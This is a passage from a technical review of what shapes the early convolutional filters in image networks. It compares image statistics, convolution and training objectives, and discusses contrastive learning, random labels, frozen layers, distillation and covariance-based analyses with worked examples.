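Hadji and Wildes support their claim that the images don't matter with Ralph Linsker's 1986 simulations, in which a layered network developed oriented filters from random noise. Linsker's network had a different objective from a classifier, because it learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.

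Even when the input to such a network is white noise, overlapping filters create correlations that the next layer can learn from. For example, if one unit adds pixels 1 and 2, and its neighbour adds pixels 2 and 3, their responses have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a pixel. Hadji and Wildes cite Linsker's work for the observation that orientation becomes stronger after the first layer. The simulations are good evidence that oriented filters in general don't require natural images, but weaker evidence that this holds for filters that act directly on pixels.

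Hadji and Wildes also fitted a Gabor-like function to every filter in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. Most of the root-mean-square errors were below 0.1. In AlexNet, the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in each later layer. The filters that fit poorly were mostly flat or had no visible structure.

These errors are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the weights. Under a common initialization rule, the weights in a 3×3 layer with 512 input channels start with a standard deviation of √(2/4608), or about 0.02. Predicting zero for every weight would then give an error of about 0.02. Hadji and Wildes don't mention rescaling the filters before the fit, so the smaller errors in deeper layers may partly reflect smaller weights. They also report no fits to random filters, and a flexible function can fit even those well when each filter has only nine weights.

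A more recent comparison gives little support to the idea that convolution is enough. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared first-layer filters trained on CIFAR-10 with four learning rules. It measured how Gabor-like each filter was by dividing the peak of the filter's spectrum by the mean. This ratio averaged 1.99 for ordinary gradient-based training and 1.73 for random filters, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 within each group. None of the four rules produced clearly more Gabor-like filters than random initialisation, although all the networks were convolutional.

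### A training objective that favours waves

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It creates two altered versions (augmentations) of each image, for example by cropping or blurring, and trains the network to give them similar outputs while keeping the outputs for different images apart. Torralba and Weiss calculated the best filters for this objective in a simple network that applies one convolutional layer, squares the responses, averages them over all positions and passes the averages through a linear layer.

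By Parseval's theorem, the average squared response to an image is

Σₖ |W(k)|² |X(k)|²,

up to a constant, where X is the Fourier transform of the image. The phases of the filter and of the image have both disappeared. An edge filter and a phase-scrambled version of it therefore give exactly the same output, and the network can't gain anything from the location of an edge within the patch.

The objective keeps different images apart and two versions of the same image together. The first part favours whitened outputs, which have equal variance in every direction. In large stationary images, the power at different frequencies is nearly independent, so measuring each frequency separately and dividing by its average power whitens the outputs. The second part favours frequencies that the augmentation hardly changes. Shifting an image so that it wraps around its borders leaves the power at every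 frequency unchanged. Torralba and Weiss prove that if the augmentation consists of such shifts, linear changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes only the highest frequencies, any selection of the remaining frequencies above zero is optimal.

The proof holds for any stationary images that meet some regularity conditions, including white noise. It shows that sinusoids are among the best filters, but other filters can do equally well if the linear layer undoes their mixing of frequencies. Torralba and Weiss prove that sinusoids are the only solution when the linear layer is fixed to a random orthogonal matrix and has as many outputs as there are filters. They also found that gradient descent hardly changes the linear layer if its initial weights are large, so training can come close to the case where that layer is fixed.

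### Choosing frequencies by waterfilling

If the augmentations add noise, some frequencies become less reliable than others. Torralba and Weiss assign each frequency a cost λ, the squared change in its power between the two versions of an image, divided by the variance of its power across images. For noise of variance σ² and average power g,

λ = (16σ²g + 8σ⁴)/g².

The total variance of the outputs is fixed at 1, and the algorithm distributes it in small portions. Each portion goes to the frequency with the smallest value of

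λ − r − r², where r = ε/(P + ε).

Here P is the variance that the frequency has already received, and ε depends on the temperature, a setting of the loss. The benefit r + r² shrinks as P grows, so the best frequency soon loses its advantage and the next one starts to receive a share of the variance. Engineers use a similar method, called waterfilling, to divide power between communication channels. The name compares the allocation to water settling in a vessel with an uneven floor.

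For example, take three frequencies with powers of 100, 10 and 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and ε = 0.5.

| Power | Cost λ | Share of the output variance | Weight on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.57 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest frequency gets no share because the noise makes it too unreliable. The other two get fairly similar shares, so the network has to weight the weaker one about nine times as heavily as the stronger. Sensitivity is therefore highest at intermediate frequencies. This resembles the partial whitening in supervised first layers, but here the cause is noise in the augmentations rather than limited training time.

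### What the trained networks learned

Torralba and Weiss trained such networks with 256 filters of 11×11 weights and 32 outputs, using both squaring and ReLUs. The training images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six artificial collections of fractal noise and dead leaves, mostly in grey. In the main experiment, the two versions of each image were equal-sized crops from different positions.

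The filters converged to sinusoids for every image collection. In networks trained on ImageNet, almost all of the 256 filters had a single frequency, and subtracting the best-fitting sinusoid left mostly noise. The filters were of the same kind even though photographs and dead leaves images contain sharp edges, while fractal noise has random phases.

These networks are a counterexample to the argument from convolution, because their filters are waves that do not fade out. They also show that edges in the training images are not enough to produce local filters.

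Most other augmentations, including blur and contrast inversion, gave the same result, as did training without any augmentation, where the loss only pushes different images apart. Horizontal flips sometimes produced filters that were the sum of two mirrored waves, which respond equally to an image and its reflection. Longer training led to higher frequencies. With crops from CIFAR-10, recognition was best after about 100 epochs and then got worse, although the contrastive loss continued to fall.

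With colour images, each filter was still a sinusoid but used only one of three colour axes: grey, red-green or blue-yellow. The theory predicts this because these axes are approximately uncorrelated in natural images. Measuring each axis separately helps to whiten the outputs, as measuring each frequency separately does.

### Partial whitening without training

To test how useful the learned filters were, Torralba and Weiss classified CIFAR-10 images by the labels of the training images with the most similar outputs. They compared the network with a method without contrastive learning. This method projects each whole image onto the top 32 principal components and divides each projection by √(λ + 0.1), where λ is now the variance along the component. The division gives the strong components nearly equal variance and keeps the weak ones small.

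The simple method classified 47% of the images correctly, about as well as the trained ReLU network with most augmentations. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from rebalancing the frequencies, not from learning to ignore shifts or blur. Someone who compared the trained network only with random weights could mistakenly conclude that the augmentations had taught it about objects.

### When stronger augmentations give local filters

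The exception was a commonly used set of augmentations, with horizontal flips, nonlinear colour changes, and crops that vary in size and aspect ratio. It produced much more local filters, and image recognition was better than with partial whitening. Torralba and Weiss suggest that local filters keep the outputs for the two versions of an image closer together.

Changes in image size could help explain why filters become local. Enlarging an image by 25% turns stripes that repeat every four pixels into stripes that repeat every five. An 11-pixel wave filter tuned to the original stripes has only about 57% of its maximum gain for the enlarged ones. A five-pixel filter tuned to the same stripes still has about 90%, because shorter filters respond to a wider range of frequencies. Training filters to give similar outputs at both sizes would therefore favour the shorter filter.

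This calculation doesn't show that size was the cause, since the stronger set changed several things at once. Flips alone gave waves in the other experiments, so changes in size, aspect ratio or colour are the likely causes. Training with each of these separately would show which is responsible. The comparison is still strong evidence that the objective matters, because the filters changed from waves to local patterns while the architecture stayed the same.

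### Training on noise or on one image

Baradad and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, used contrastive learning to train networks on artificial images, including fractal noise, dead-leaves patterns and the output of an image generator with random weights. According to Torralba and Weiss, the resulting networks were remarkably accurate at recognising real photographs. None of the training images contained real objects, so networks can learn useful features without them.

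The statistics of the artificial images still matter. In Torralba and Weiss's experiments, networks trained on other images recognised CIFAR-10 images better when the power spectrum of the training images was closer to that of CIFAR-10. A network trained on noise with a mismatched spectrum learns filters that respond to the wrong frequencies for the images it must recognise.

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2020), in *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, trained networks on a single real image with strong augmentation. The three methods they tested, all of which learn without labels, could train the first few layers about as well as training on millions of labeled images, but the deeper layers were worse.

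A single image can supply the patch statistics that a first layer depends on, though not the variety of objects that deeper layers need. A photograph of 1,000×1,000 pixels contains about 980,000 positions for an 11×11 filter. Many of these patches are nearly the same, but together they include edges at many orientations and contrasts.

### Which observations separate the explanations

| Observation | Higher-order statistics | Convolution | Objective |
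|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks learn local filters from sharp-edged images but not from Gaussian ones | Explains the difference | Not necessary | Same in both cases |
| Convolutional networks learn waves from photographs with simple augmentations | Not sufficient | Not sufficient | Explains the waves |
| Stronger augmentations make the filters local | Doesn't explain the change by itself | Doesn't explain the change | Explains the change |
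| AlexNet learns local, oriented filters | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| One augmented photograph is enough for the early layers | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last two observations are the most famous, but they don't help to choose between the explanations, because AlexNet and training on a single photograph both combine convolution, photographic input full of edges and a demanding objective. They differ only in the number of images.

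The first three are most consistent with a combination of image statistics and the training objective. Edges create a difference between local filters and phase-scrambled ones that a network can detect, and the objective determines whether detecting it reduces the loss. Convolution limits filter size and multiplies the number of patches, but there is no good evidence that it makes the weights fade out within a patch.

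It is also unclear whether local filters require edges, because the changes of size in the strong augmentations could favour short filters even for images without edges. Training the same network with the same augmentations on phase-randomised photographs would test this. If the filters became waves again, local filters would need both edges and a suitable objective, but if they remained local, the objective alone would be enough.

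## Whether the filters reflect the task

In contrastive training, the objective can determine whether filters become waves or local edges. An image classifier's objective instead depends on labels such as "cat" and "truck". Many people assume its first-layer filters look the way they do because they help tell such classes apart.

### The argument from convergence

The usual argument is that first-layer filters must be good for recognising objects, because networks with different starting weights and architectures learn similar ones, and training changes the weights only to reduce classification errors.

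Chowers and Weiss's experiments led them to reject one possible explanation for the energy profiles they measured, that intermediate spatial frequencies are the best guide to what an object is. The explanation sounds plausible for photographs, because high frequencies are often noisy and very low ones depend heavily on the lighting. Human vision is also most sensitive to intermediate frequencies.

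The networks converge, at least in their energy profiles, but they also share a learning algorithm and similar training images, which could produce the same filters whether or not the filters are useful. The profiles learned from random labels support this explanation, since they closely match those learned from true labels. People also cite how well early filters often work in networks for other tasks, but if a filter suits almost any task, that is weak evidence that a particular task shaped it.

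### Freezing a random first layer

A deep network can recognize images almost as well without a preference for intermediate frequencies in its first layer. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights, which have no such preference. Freezing the layer reduced the performance of the shallow networks most. The gap shrank with depth until the two versions had almost the same loss and accuracy on both training and validation images.

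Chowers and Weiss conclude that the later layers learn to compensate. In the example of the two grey pixels, suppose the frozen filters are (1, 0.5) and (0.3, 1). If the next layer multiplies their responses by 1.53 and −1.76 and adds the results, it gets the response of the difference filter, (1, −1). A shallow network has fewer layers that can compensate, which may be why it loses more.

The ReLU discards some responses, but enough usually remain to reconstruct the patch exactly. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 values, so 27 active filters are enough. The first layer of these VGG networks has 64 filters. With zero bias, each random filter has an even chance of being active for a given patch, so at least 27 are active about 92% of the time.

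This calculation also suggests that the result might not hold for AlexNet, which has 96 first-layer filters for patches of 363 values. A random first layer would lose most directions in the patch and keep mostly local brightness, which dominates the variance of photographs. The experiment on small CIFAR-10 images therefore doesn't show that AlexNet could do without learned filters.

For deep VGG networks, however, the classification loss doesn't require the learned profile. Chowers and Weiss point out that another way of searching for weights, such as genetic programming, could reach an equally low training loss without producing the same profile. The profile's usefulness alone therefore can't explain why gradient descent produces it every time.

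### Labels based on one component

The labels can still change the filters if they depend strongly enough on the patches. To test this, Chowers and Weiss gave the CIFAR-10 images new labels. For one principal component u, they calculated the total energy of each image,

Σⱼ (xⱼ · u)²,

where xⱼ is the patch at position j. They sorted the images by this energy and divided them into ten classes of equal size. Repeating this for every component gave 27 datasets with the same images but different labels.

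Replacing the original labels with the new ones reduced the correlation between the profiles learned from true and random labels from 0.90 to around zero. The drop was larger when the labels depended on a component that networks trained on random labels hardly learn. The filters therefore reflect the task, and the match between the two profiles depends on how weakly ordinary labels are related to individual patches.

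The linear formula for the energy profile doesn't fully explain this change. Suppose the projection on a component is +3 or −3 in one class and +1 or −1 in the other, with both signs equally common. The average projection is zero in both classes, so the linear network learns nothing from it. With a ReLU and no bias, a filter along the component has a mean activation of 1.5 in one class and 0.5 in the other, and later layers can use this difference.

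Ordinary datasets may contain similar cues by accident, for example if most pictures of one class come from the same camera. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers found that networks are prone to learning low-level, high-frequency features when those features predict the class. People are very unlikely to rely on such features and strongly prefer shape.

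### Replaceable before training, needed afterwards

A network that can learn without certain filters may still depend on them if it was trained with them. Suppose a trained network has the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its next layer uses only the second response, the difference. If we replace the filters with (1, 0.5) and (0.3, 1), the next layer still uses the second response, but that response now mostly reflects brightness and has a correlation of −0.12 with the difference. The network fails, even though retraining the next layer would repair it completely.

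Freezing the first layer at random weights before training tests whether a network can learn to work without the usual filters. To find out whether a trained network uses its filters, an experimenter has to remove or replace them and measure accuracy before any retraining.

Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, did this with parts of filters. They took VGG16 and ResNet50 models already trained on ImageNet and wrote each 3×3 filter channel as a sum of the nine patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which are the combinations of constant, slope and bend described earlier. They then deleted the highest-frequency patterns from every 3×3 filter.

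Accuracy immediately fell significantly, so the trained networks were using the deleted patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned the remaining weights for eight epochs. With only three patterns per filter, ResNet50 recovered to 94% of its original accuracy and VGG16 to 92%, so the networks could largely learn to do without the deleted patterns.

This experiment covered the 3×3 filters in all layers, so it can't show how much the first layer contributed. The first layer is only one of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers. In the standard ResNet50, the first layer has 7×7 filters, so the restriction didn't apply to it.

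The colour experiment by Alsallakh and colleagues is also a removal test, because they didn't retrain ResNet-18 after changing its input. It shows that the network uses colour, but not which filters are responsible.

The effect of removing a first-layer filter depends on how it is removed. In the two-pixel example, the sum filter has a mean activation of 0.55 at zero bias. Setting all its activations to zero also removes this average, which the next layer's biases have adjusted to. Replacing them with 0.55 removes only the variation from patch to patch, so any loss of accuracy then comes from lost information. If two filters are nearly identical, removing either one may have little effect even though the network's accuracy depends on the pattern they both detect.

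### What three patterns can do

The three patterns that Frija-Altarac and Toews kept are the constant, the horizontal slope and the vertical slope. Combining them can produce any filter whose weights form a flat or tilted plane. They accounted for 79% of the filters' energy (the sum of their squared weights) in the original VGG16 and 62% in the original ResNet50.

Such a filter can detect a step from dark to light but can't single out a thin line. Two layers together can do this. If we ignore the ReLU between them, applying the slope (−1, 0, 1) twice gives (1, 0, −2, 0, 1), which compares a pixel with pixels on both sides. As with random first layers, additional layers can make up for a restriction on single filters.

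Frija-Altarac and Toews also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 with restricted filters. The table shows their validation accuracy.

| Patterns allowed per filter | VGG16 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| 3 (constant and both slopes) | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| 6 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| 9 (no restriction) | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With three patterns, the networks kept 91% and 92% of their full accuracy, but VGG16 made 24% more errors than without the restriction, and ResNet20 made 17% more.

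With only the constant pattern, every filter blurs its input, but both networks still performed far above the 1% chance level. They could compare colours because each input channel has its own weight. ResNet20 also adds each block's input to its output, so it can subtract a blurred map from a sharper one, leaving the edges. This may be why it did better than VGG16 under the strictest restriction.

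Any three parameters per filter might recover much of the accuracy, so the three low-frequency patterns may not be special. Training with three high-frequency patterns, or three random ones, would separate the effect of low frequencies from the effect of having fewer parameters.

### Filters from differences between classes

Two theories from 2026 derive early filters from the relation between images and labels, which the patch covariance leaves out. In Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, the central quantity for the first layer is

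D = E[y x xᵀ],

where y is the label and the average runs over images and, in a convolutional network, positions. Apart from the label, this is the formula for the patch covariance of patches with mean zero. If y is +1 for half of the images and −1 for the other half, D is half the difference between the two classes' covariances.

The researchers analysed gradient descent with very small initial weights, training one layer at a time. Early in training, a filter w changes at each step by approximately

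h(c₀ E[y x] + c₁ D w),

where h is the learning rate and c₀ and c₁ are random numbers that differ between filters. The first term moves the filter towards the patches that best predict the label linearly. The second makes it grow or shrink along each eigenvector of D at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. Because c₁ can have either sign, eigenvectors with large negative eigenvalues matter as much as those with large positive ones.

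For example, suppose the sum of the two grey pixels has variance 1.9 in both classes, but the difference has variance 0.15 in one class and 0.05 in the other. The patch covariance is the same as before, and the sum still dominates it. But in D, the sum has eigenvalue 0 and the difference has eigenvalue 0.05, so the filters should learn the difference.

With limited data, chance can reverse this result. For Gaussian patches, the estimated eigenvalue for the sum has a standard deviation of about 3.3/√n, where n is the number of independent patches. This is 0.33 with 100 patches, much larger than the real effect of 0.05, and 0.033 with 10,000. The task therefore starts to determine the strongest direction only after several thousand patches. With fewer patches, the high-variance direction is usually the strongest.

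This helps reconcile the theory with the experiments on random labels. If the labels are random, only the chance part of D remains, and it is largest along the components with the most variance. If the labels depend on the energy of one component, as in the relabelling test, D has a large eigenvalue along that component.

Ordinary labels may lie in between. Their correlations with the patch components are close to zero, but a weak correlation can matter in a large dataset. Even if we count each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a single independent sample, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.004. A real correlation of 0.02 would be more than four times that standard deviation, though it would look like zero on most plots.

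Dandi and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called neural low-degree filtering. It keeps the eigenvectors of D with the largest absolute eigenvalues, mixes them at random and applies a nonlinear function. It then repeats the procedure on the result for the next layer. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images divided into animals and vehicles. With little data and few training steps, it did better than networks trained layer by layer with gradient descent.

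The algorithm therefore finds useful features from the labels, but its accuracy alone doesn't prove that ordinary networks find theirs in the same way. The derivation assumes very small initial weights and covers only a short phase at the start of training. Standard training updates all layers at once from larger weights.

### Recovering filters with Stein's identity

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method*, address the different problem of estimating filters without training a network. They assume that the label Y depends on the image through a few filters followed by an unknown function. Their method uses an identity that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981.

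Write an image as a matrix X with one patch per row, and the filters as the columns of a matrix B. If the expected label is f(XB), then

E[Y s(X)] = E[∇f] Bᵀ,

where ∇f contains the derivatives of f with respect to the filter responses, and s(X) is the score, the negative gradient of the logarithm of the image's probability density. Every row of the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the filters. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions shared by the rows of a matrix, therefore recovers the space that the filters span.

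For Gaussian images, the score is the inverse covariance of the whole image multiplied by the image minus its mean. The method then amounts to averaging the images, weighted by their labels, and correcting the average for pixel correlations. The same correction recovered a filter from an average weighted by that filter's activations, but here the weights are the labels of whole images.

In simulations with 28×28 images and one or three filters of 4×4 pixels, Yang and colleagues' statistical method recovered the filters more accurately than networks trained with Adam, even when the networks had exactly the right architecture. The gap narrowed as the number of images rose from 500 to 2,500. The statistical method had an advantage in this comparison because it used the known distribution of the images, which Adam didn't.

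They also predicted scores on a 30-point cognitive test from 10,590 brain images, ten slices from each of 1,059 scans. Here they estimated the score function from the data by treating the images as Gaussian. Features from the estimated filters gave smaller prediction errors than raw pixels or filters trained with Adam.

Three limitations affect what this implies for ordinary first layers. The theory covers patches that don't overlap, whereas most first-layer filters move by less than their own width at each step. The average derivative of f must not be zero, so the method misses a filter if the label depends only on the square of its response. The method also recovers only the space that the filters span. For three filters with 16 weights each, knowing that space rules out most possible filters, but the 64 filters in VGG's first layer usually span all 27 dimensions of the patch, so knowing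 their span doesn't rule out any.

### Learning from an event camera

Changing what a network learns to predict while keeping the photographs the same gives more direct evidence that the task influences the filters. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a network trained on recordings from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness at each pixel. The camera recorded ImageNet photographs displayed on a monitor, so every recording had a matching photograph.

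This network served as a teacher for a ResNet-34 that saw only the photographs, a procedure called knowledge distillation. The student minimised

(1 − α) × label error + α × 9 × teacher error,

where the teacher error measures how far its predicted class probabilities are from the teacher's. (The factor of 9 comes from a standard rescaling.) An ordinary network has α = 0. One student had α = 1 and learned only from the teacher, and another had α = 0.2. Even at α = 0.2, the teacher error has a weight of 1.8 and the label error only 0.8.

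| Training | ImageNet accuracy | First-layer filters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.9% | Many noisy, high-frequency patterns |
| Labels and teacher | 69.7% | Correlations close to those with labels only |
| Teacher only | 53.5% | Smoother, with much higher correlations between colours and between neighbouring weights |

The filters of the student with α = 1 included single-colour, colour-opponent and Gabor-like patterns. All the students were trained on photographs from ImageNet, so differences in the photographs can't explain why this student's filters differed from the others'.

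However, the label error was computed on strongly altered photographs and the teacher error on mildly altered ones, so the student with α = 1 was trained only on mild alterations and the ordinary network only on strong ones. Changes in augmentation alone can affect first-layer filters, although Kihara and colleagues argue that they don't explain this result. The teacher's accuracy was also only 48.43%, and its probabilities contain different information from single labels. Comparing the student with α = 1 to one trained the same way, with the same augmentations, but using a similarly inaccurate teacher trained on ordinary photographs, would isolate the effect of the event camera.

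The student with α = 0.2 behaved differently from the ordinary network even though its first-layer correlations hardly changed. In images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its accuracy on grey photographs was 64.6%, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary network. These differences probably come largely from later layers, although averages over all the first-layer filters could hide changes in a few of them.

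Kihara and colleagues also trained students with other teachers. The table shows changes from the ordinary network in percentage points, where positive numbers mean better performance.

| Teacher's training images | Photographs with shifted hues | Sketches | High-frequency noise | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-camera recordings | +3.6 | +4.4 | +17.4 | +1.6 |
| Edge maps | +4.3 | +4.2 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
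| Simulated events | −3.4 | −3.2 | +18.9 | −5.4 |

Edge maps helped about as much as event data with colours and sketches, and simulated events did at least as well with noise. Kihara and colleagues therefore claim only that, among the methods they tested, the combination of benefits is specific to event data. The gains were smaller in the largest networks. Recordings of a monitor also lack the depth and range of brightness of real scenes.

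### Fixed Gabor filters

Other researchers replace the learned first layer with filters chosen in advance. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, added fixed banks of Gabor filters to standard networks. These networks were more robust to noise and about 20–35% more accurate on new kinds of test images than networks trained end to end. Freeman (2026), in *Making neural networks more neural*, describes a similar result by Kang and colleagues, whose network has fixed receptive fields in its first layer. After training on photographs, it performed well on sketches, unlike conventional networks.

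In the frozen VGG networks, random and learned filters gave similar accuracy on CIFAR-10's own validation images, but these results show that the choice of filters can matter much more when the test images differ from the training images. They also count against the usefulness argument, because filters not shaped by any task generalised better than learned ones. Learned filters can exploit any pattern that predicts the training labels, including the low-level cues that Malhotra and colleagues studied.

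The benefit of a fixed Gabor bank may not require the Gabor shape. The bank also limits which frequencies reach the later layers, and fixing any filters prevents the first layer from adapting to accidental cues. A comparison with fixed filters that have the same frequency content but scrambled phases would test whether the shape matters. Fixed random filters would test the effect of fixing alone.

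### Inferences and the controls they need

| Observation | Tempting conclusion | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks learn similar filters | The filters are useful for the task | Train on random labels, and on images with different patch statistics |
| A deep network learns equally well with a frozen random first layer | Trained networks don't use their first-layer filters | Replace the filters after training and test without retraining |
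| Accuracy falls when a trained filter is removed | Recognition requires this filter | Retrain the later layers without it |
| Labels based on one patch component change the filters | Ordinary labels shape the filters just as strongly | Measure how strongly ordinary labels depend on the patches |
| A new teacher changes the student's filters | The teacher's training images caused the change | Use an equally accurate teacher trained on photographs, with the same augmentations |
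| Fixed Gabor filters improve accuracy on unfamiliar images | The Gabor shape is responsible | Use fixed random filters, and fixed filters with the same spectra but scrambled phases |
| Three low-frequency patterns per filter preserve most of the accuracy | First-layer filters need no fine detail | Restrict only the first layer, and compare with three other patterns |

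## Early layers after the first

The patch covariance determines the variance of every first-layer response because those responses are linear in the pixels. The second layer's input has passed through the ReLU, which isn't linear, so two sets of images with the same pixel covariance can produce second-layer responses with different variances.

### Upright and diagonal edges

Let u be a 3×3 grey pattern that gets steadily brighter from left to right and v one that gets steadily brighter from bottom to top, both with norm 1. Two sets of images each contain four equally common patches. The patches in the first set are √2u, −√2u, √2v and −√2v, which are soft vertical and horizontal edges. Those in the second are u + v, u − v, −u + v and −u − v, which are soft diagonal edges of the same strength. Both sets have mean zero and covariance uuᵀ + vvᵀ, so any first-layer filter has the same response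 variance on both.

The table shows the results when u and v are also the two first-layer filters, with zero bias. The last column is for Gaussian patches with the same covariance.

| | Upright edges | Diagonal edges | Gaussian patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of each activation | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Variance of each activation | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
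| Covariance of the two activations | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Response variance of the second-layer filter (1, −1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The second-layer filter (1, −1) subtracts one activation from the other. Its response variance is twice as high for upright edges as for diagonal ones, although the pixel covariance is the same.

For Gaussian patches the pixel covariance is still enough, because it determines the whole distribution. If two first-layer responses have mean zero, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, their activations at zero bias satisfy

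E[a₁a₂] = σ₁σ₂ [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/(2π).

Comparing this formula with the activations on photographs shows how much the second layer's input depends on structure that the pixel covariance doesn't capture. Differences in contrast alone have some effect. In the earlier mixture of smooth and busy patches, two filters whose responses are independent within each group have responses that are uncorrelated overall, but activations with a correlation of 0.07.

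### Weights that don't form a picture

A second-layer filter in VGG has 3×3×64 = 576 weights, and each one multiplies a first-layer activation instead of a pixel. If there were no ReLU between the layers, we could combine this filter with the first-layer filters into a single 5×5×3 filter and display it as an image. Because of the ReLU, that image can completely misrepresent what the second-layer filter responds to.

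Suppose a second-layer unit adds the activations of an edge filter w and its negative, −w, as some units in InceptionV1 do. The two filters cancel, so the combined picture is blank, but their activations for a patch x add up to |w·x|. A response-weighted average of the patches is also blank if each patch is as common as its negative, because the two contribute |w·x|x and −|w·x|x.

### The covariance of the activations

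The same comparison is possible one layer up if we replace the pixels with the second layer's actual input. Let a be the vector of activations that a second-layer filter v sees at one position, and T the covariance of a. Then

Var(v·a + b) = vᵀTv,

exactly as before, since the derivation used only the linearity of the filter. Alignment and energy profiles can also be calculated with T in place of the patch covariance. Stationarity carries over too, because convolution and the ReLU do the same thing at every position. If the network skips positions or pools, this holds only for shifts by whole steps.

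T depends on the first layer's weights, whereas the pixel covariance exists before training starts. If second-layer filters match T, the filters and T may have changed together during training. Freezing the first layer before training the second would show whether the filters adapt to a fixed input.

Comparing filters between two networks is also harder after the first layer. All first layers receive red, green and blue in the same order, but the order of their output channels is arbitrary. If two networks learn the same two channels in opposite orders, a second-layer filter with weights (1, 2) in one network is equivalent to a filter with weights (2, 1) in the other.

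### Separating space from channels

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, dealt with this problem by treating the spatial part of the weights separately from the channels. They trained VGG networks and calculated the covariance of the spatial weights in each layer, averaged over all input and output channels. The leading eigenvectors were nearly the same in every layer from the second onwards, but different in the first. These later eigenvectors also looked alike for 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 filters, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and, with slight distortions, for random labels.

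As with first-layer alignment, roughly stationary weights alone would produce some of this agreement, whatever the images contain. The exact patterns may also matter little for accuracy. Guth and Ménard cite work by Cazenavette and colleagues in which networks performed about as well with spatial filters frozen at random weights.

Guth and Ménard then built networks whose fixed spatial filters were the first five eigenvectors and their negatives. Each layer applies these ten filters to every channel, followed by a ReLU and normalisation, and learns only how to mix the resulting channels. These networks kept most of the original accuracy.

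To compare the learned mixing weights of two networks, they looked for a rotation or reflection A that best maps one network's activations φ(x) onto the other's, φ′(x), by minimising

E‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖².

In the two-channel example, A swaps the channels. A filter w in the next layer of the first network then corresponds to Aw in the second, so the weight covariances become comparable.

A layer often has about as many filters as each filter has weights, or fewer, so chance strongly affects the eigenvalues. When the two numbers are equal, purely random weights can produce eigenvalues up to four times the true variance. Guth and Ménard therefore set eigenvalues below the corresponding limit to zero and shrank the rest.

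### What the networks share

Networks trained on different image collections had similar channel eigenvectors over a range of layers, even when the collections were subsets of ImageNet with no classes in common. The similarity decreased in deeper layers, whose weights have to suit the particular classes.

The labels mattered much more than they do for first-layer energy profiles. Guth and Ménard used a scale on which 0 is the similarity to a randomly rotated covariance and 1 is the similarity expected when only sampling noise differs. On this scale, the similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels was only about 0.2. But two networks trained on different random labels were very similar up to the fifth layer.

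This suggests that the task influences the channel weights after the first layer, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the networks with random labels trained four times as long. The method also requires activations that match well after a rotation; otherwise, a low score could partly reflect poor matching. Training the networks with true labels for equally long and reporting the matching error for each layer would address both problems.

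All the collections consisted of photographs, so the agreement between them doesn't show which image statistics are responsible. Repeating the comparison on surrogate images with the same power spectrum would test whether second-order statistics are enough.

The method comes from an earlier paper, *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth and three colleagues, 2023), which replaced the weights of a trained network with random samples that had the same covariances. In sufficiently wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the relevant information was in the covariances rather than the individual units. This extends the resampling experiment by Maennel and colleagues from the first layer to seven hidden layers. But these networks had fixed spatial filters, and Guth and colleagues note that samples from a single Gaussian can't reproduce the frequency and orientation selectivity of ordinary spatial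 filters.

### Eleven layers of principal components

Passi and colleagues used covariances to build a network rather than analyse one. Each of its 11 layers applies nine fixed wavelet filters to every channel. Eight detect edges and stripes at different orientations, and the ninth blurs the channel. The network takes the magnitude of the oriented responses, which discards their phase, and normalises the results. It then averages each channel over the whole image, calculates the covariance of these averages across images, and uses the top principal components as weights for mixing the channels.

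Three colours and nine wavelets give 27 channels in the first layer, and the network keeps all 27 principal components, so this layer rotates the channels without discarding any. The second layer has 27 × 9 = 243 channels after filtering and keeps 64, so compression starts there.

To test the last layer, the researchers showed people a group of 24 images that either all strongly activated one channel or all gave it its lowest values. People then saw two other groups of 24 images, one from the channel's high end and one from its low end, and chose which better matched the first group. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

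| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with random channel mixing | 0.68 |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 0.60 |
| Principal components in all layers | 0.87 |
| Trained with labels on a million images | 0.96 |

Fitting only the last layer was no better than leaving the whole network untrained, so the last layer's principal components were useful only after the earlier layers had also been fitted. An earlier version, *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold* (2025), used 100,000 images for fitting instead of 10,000.

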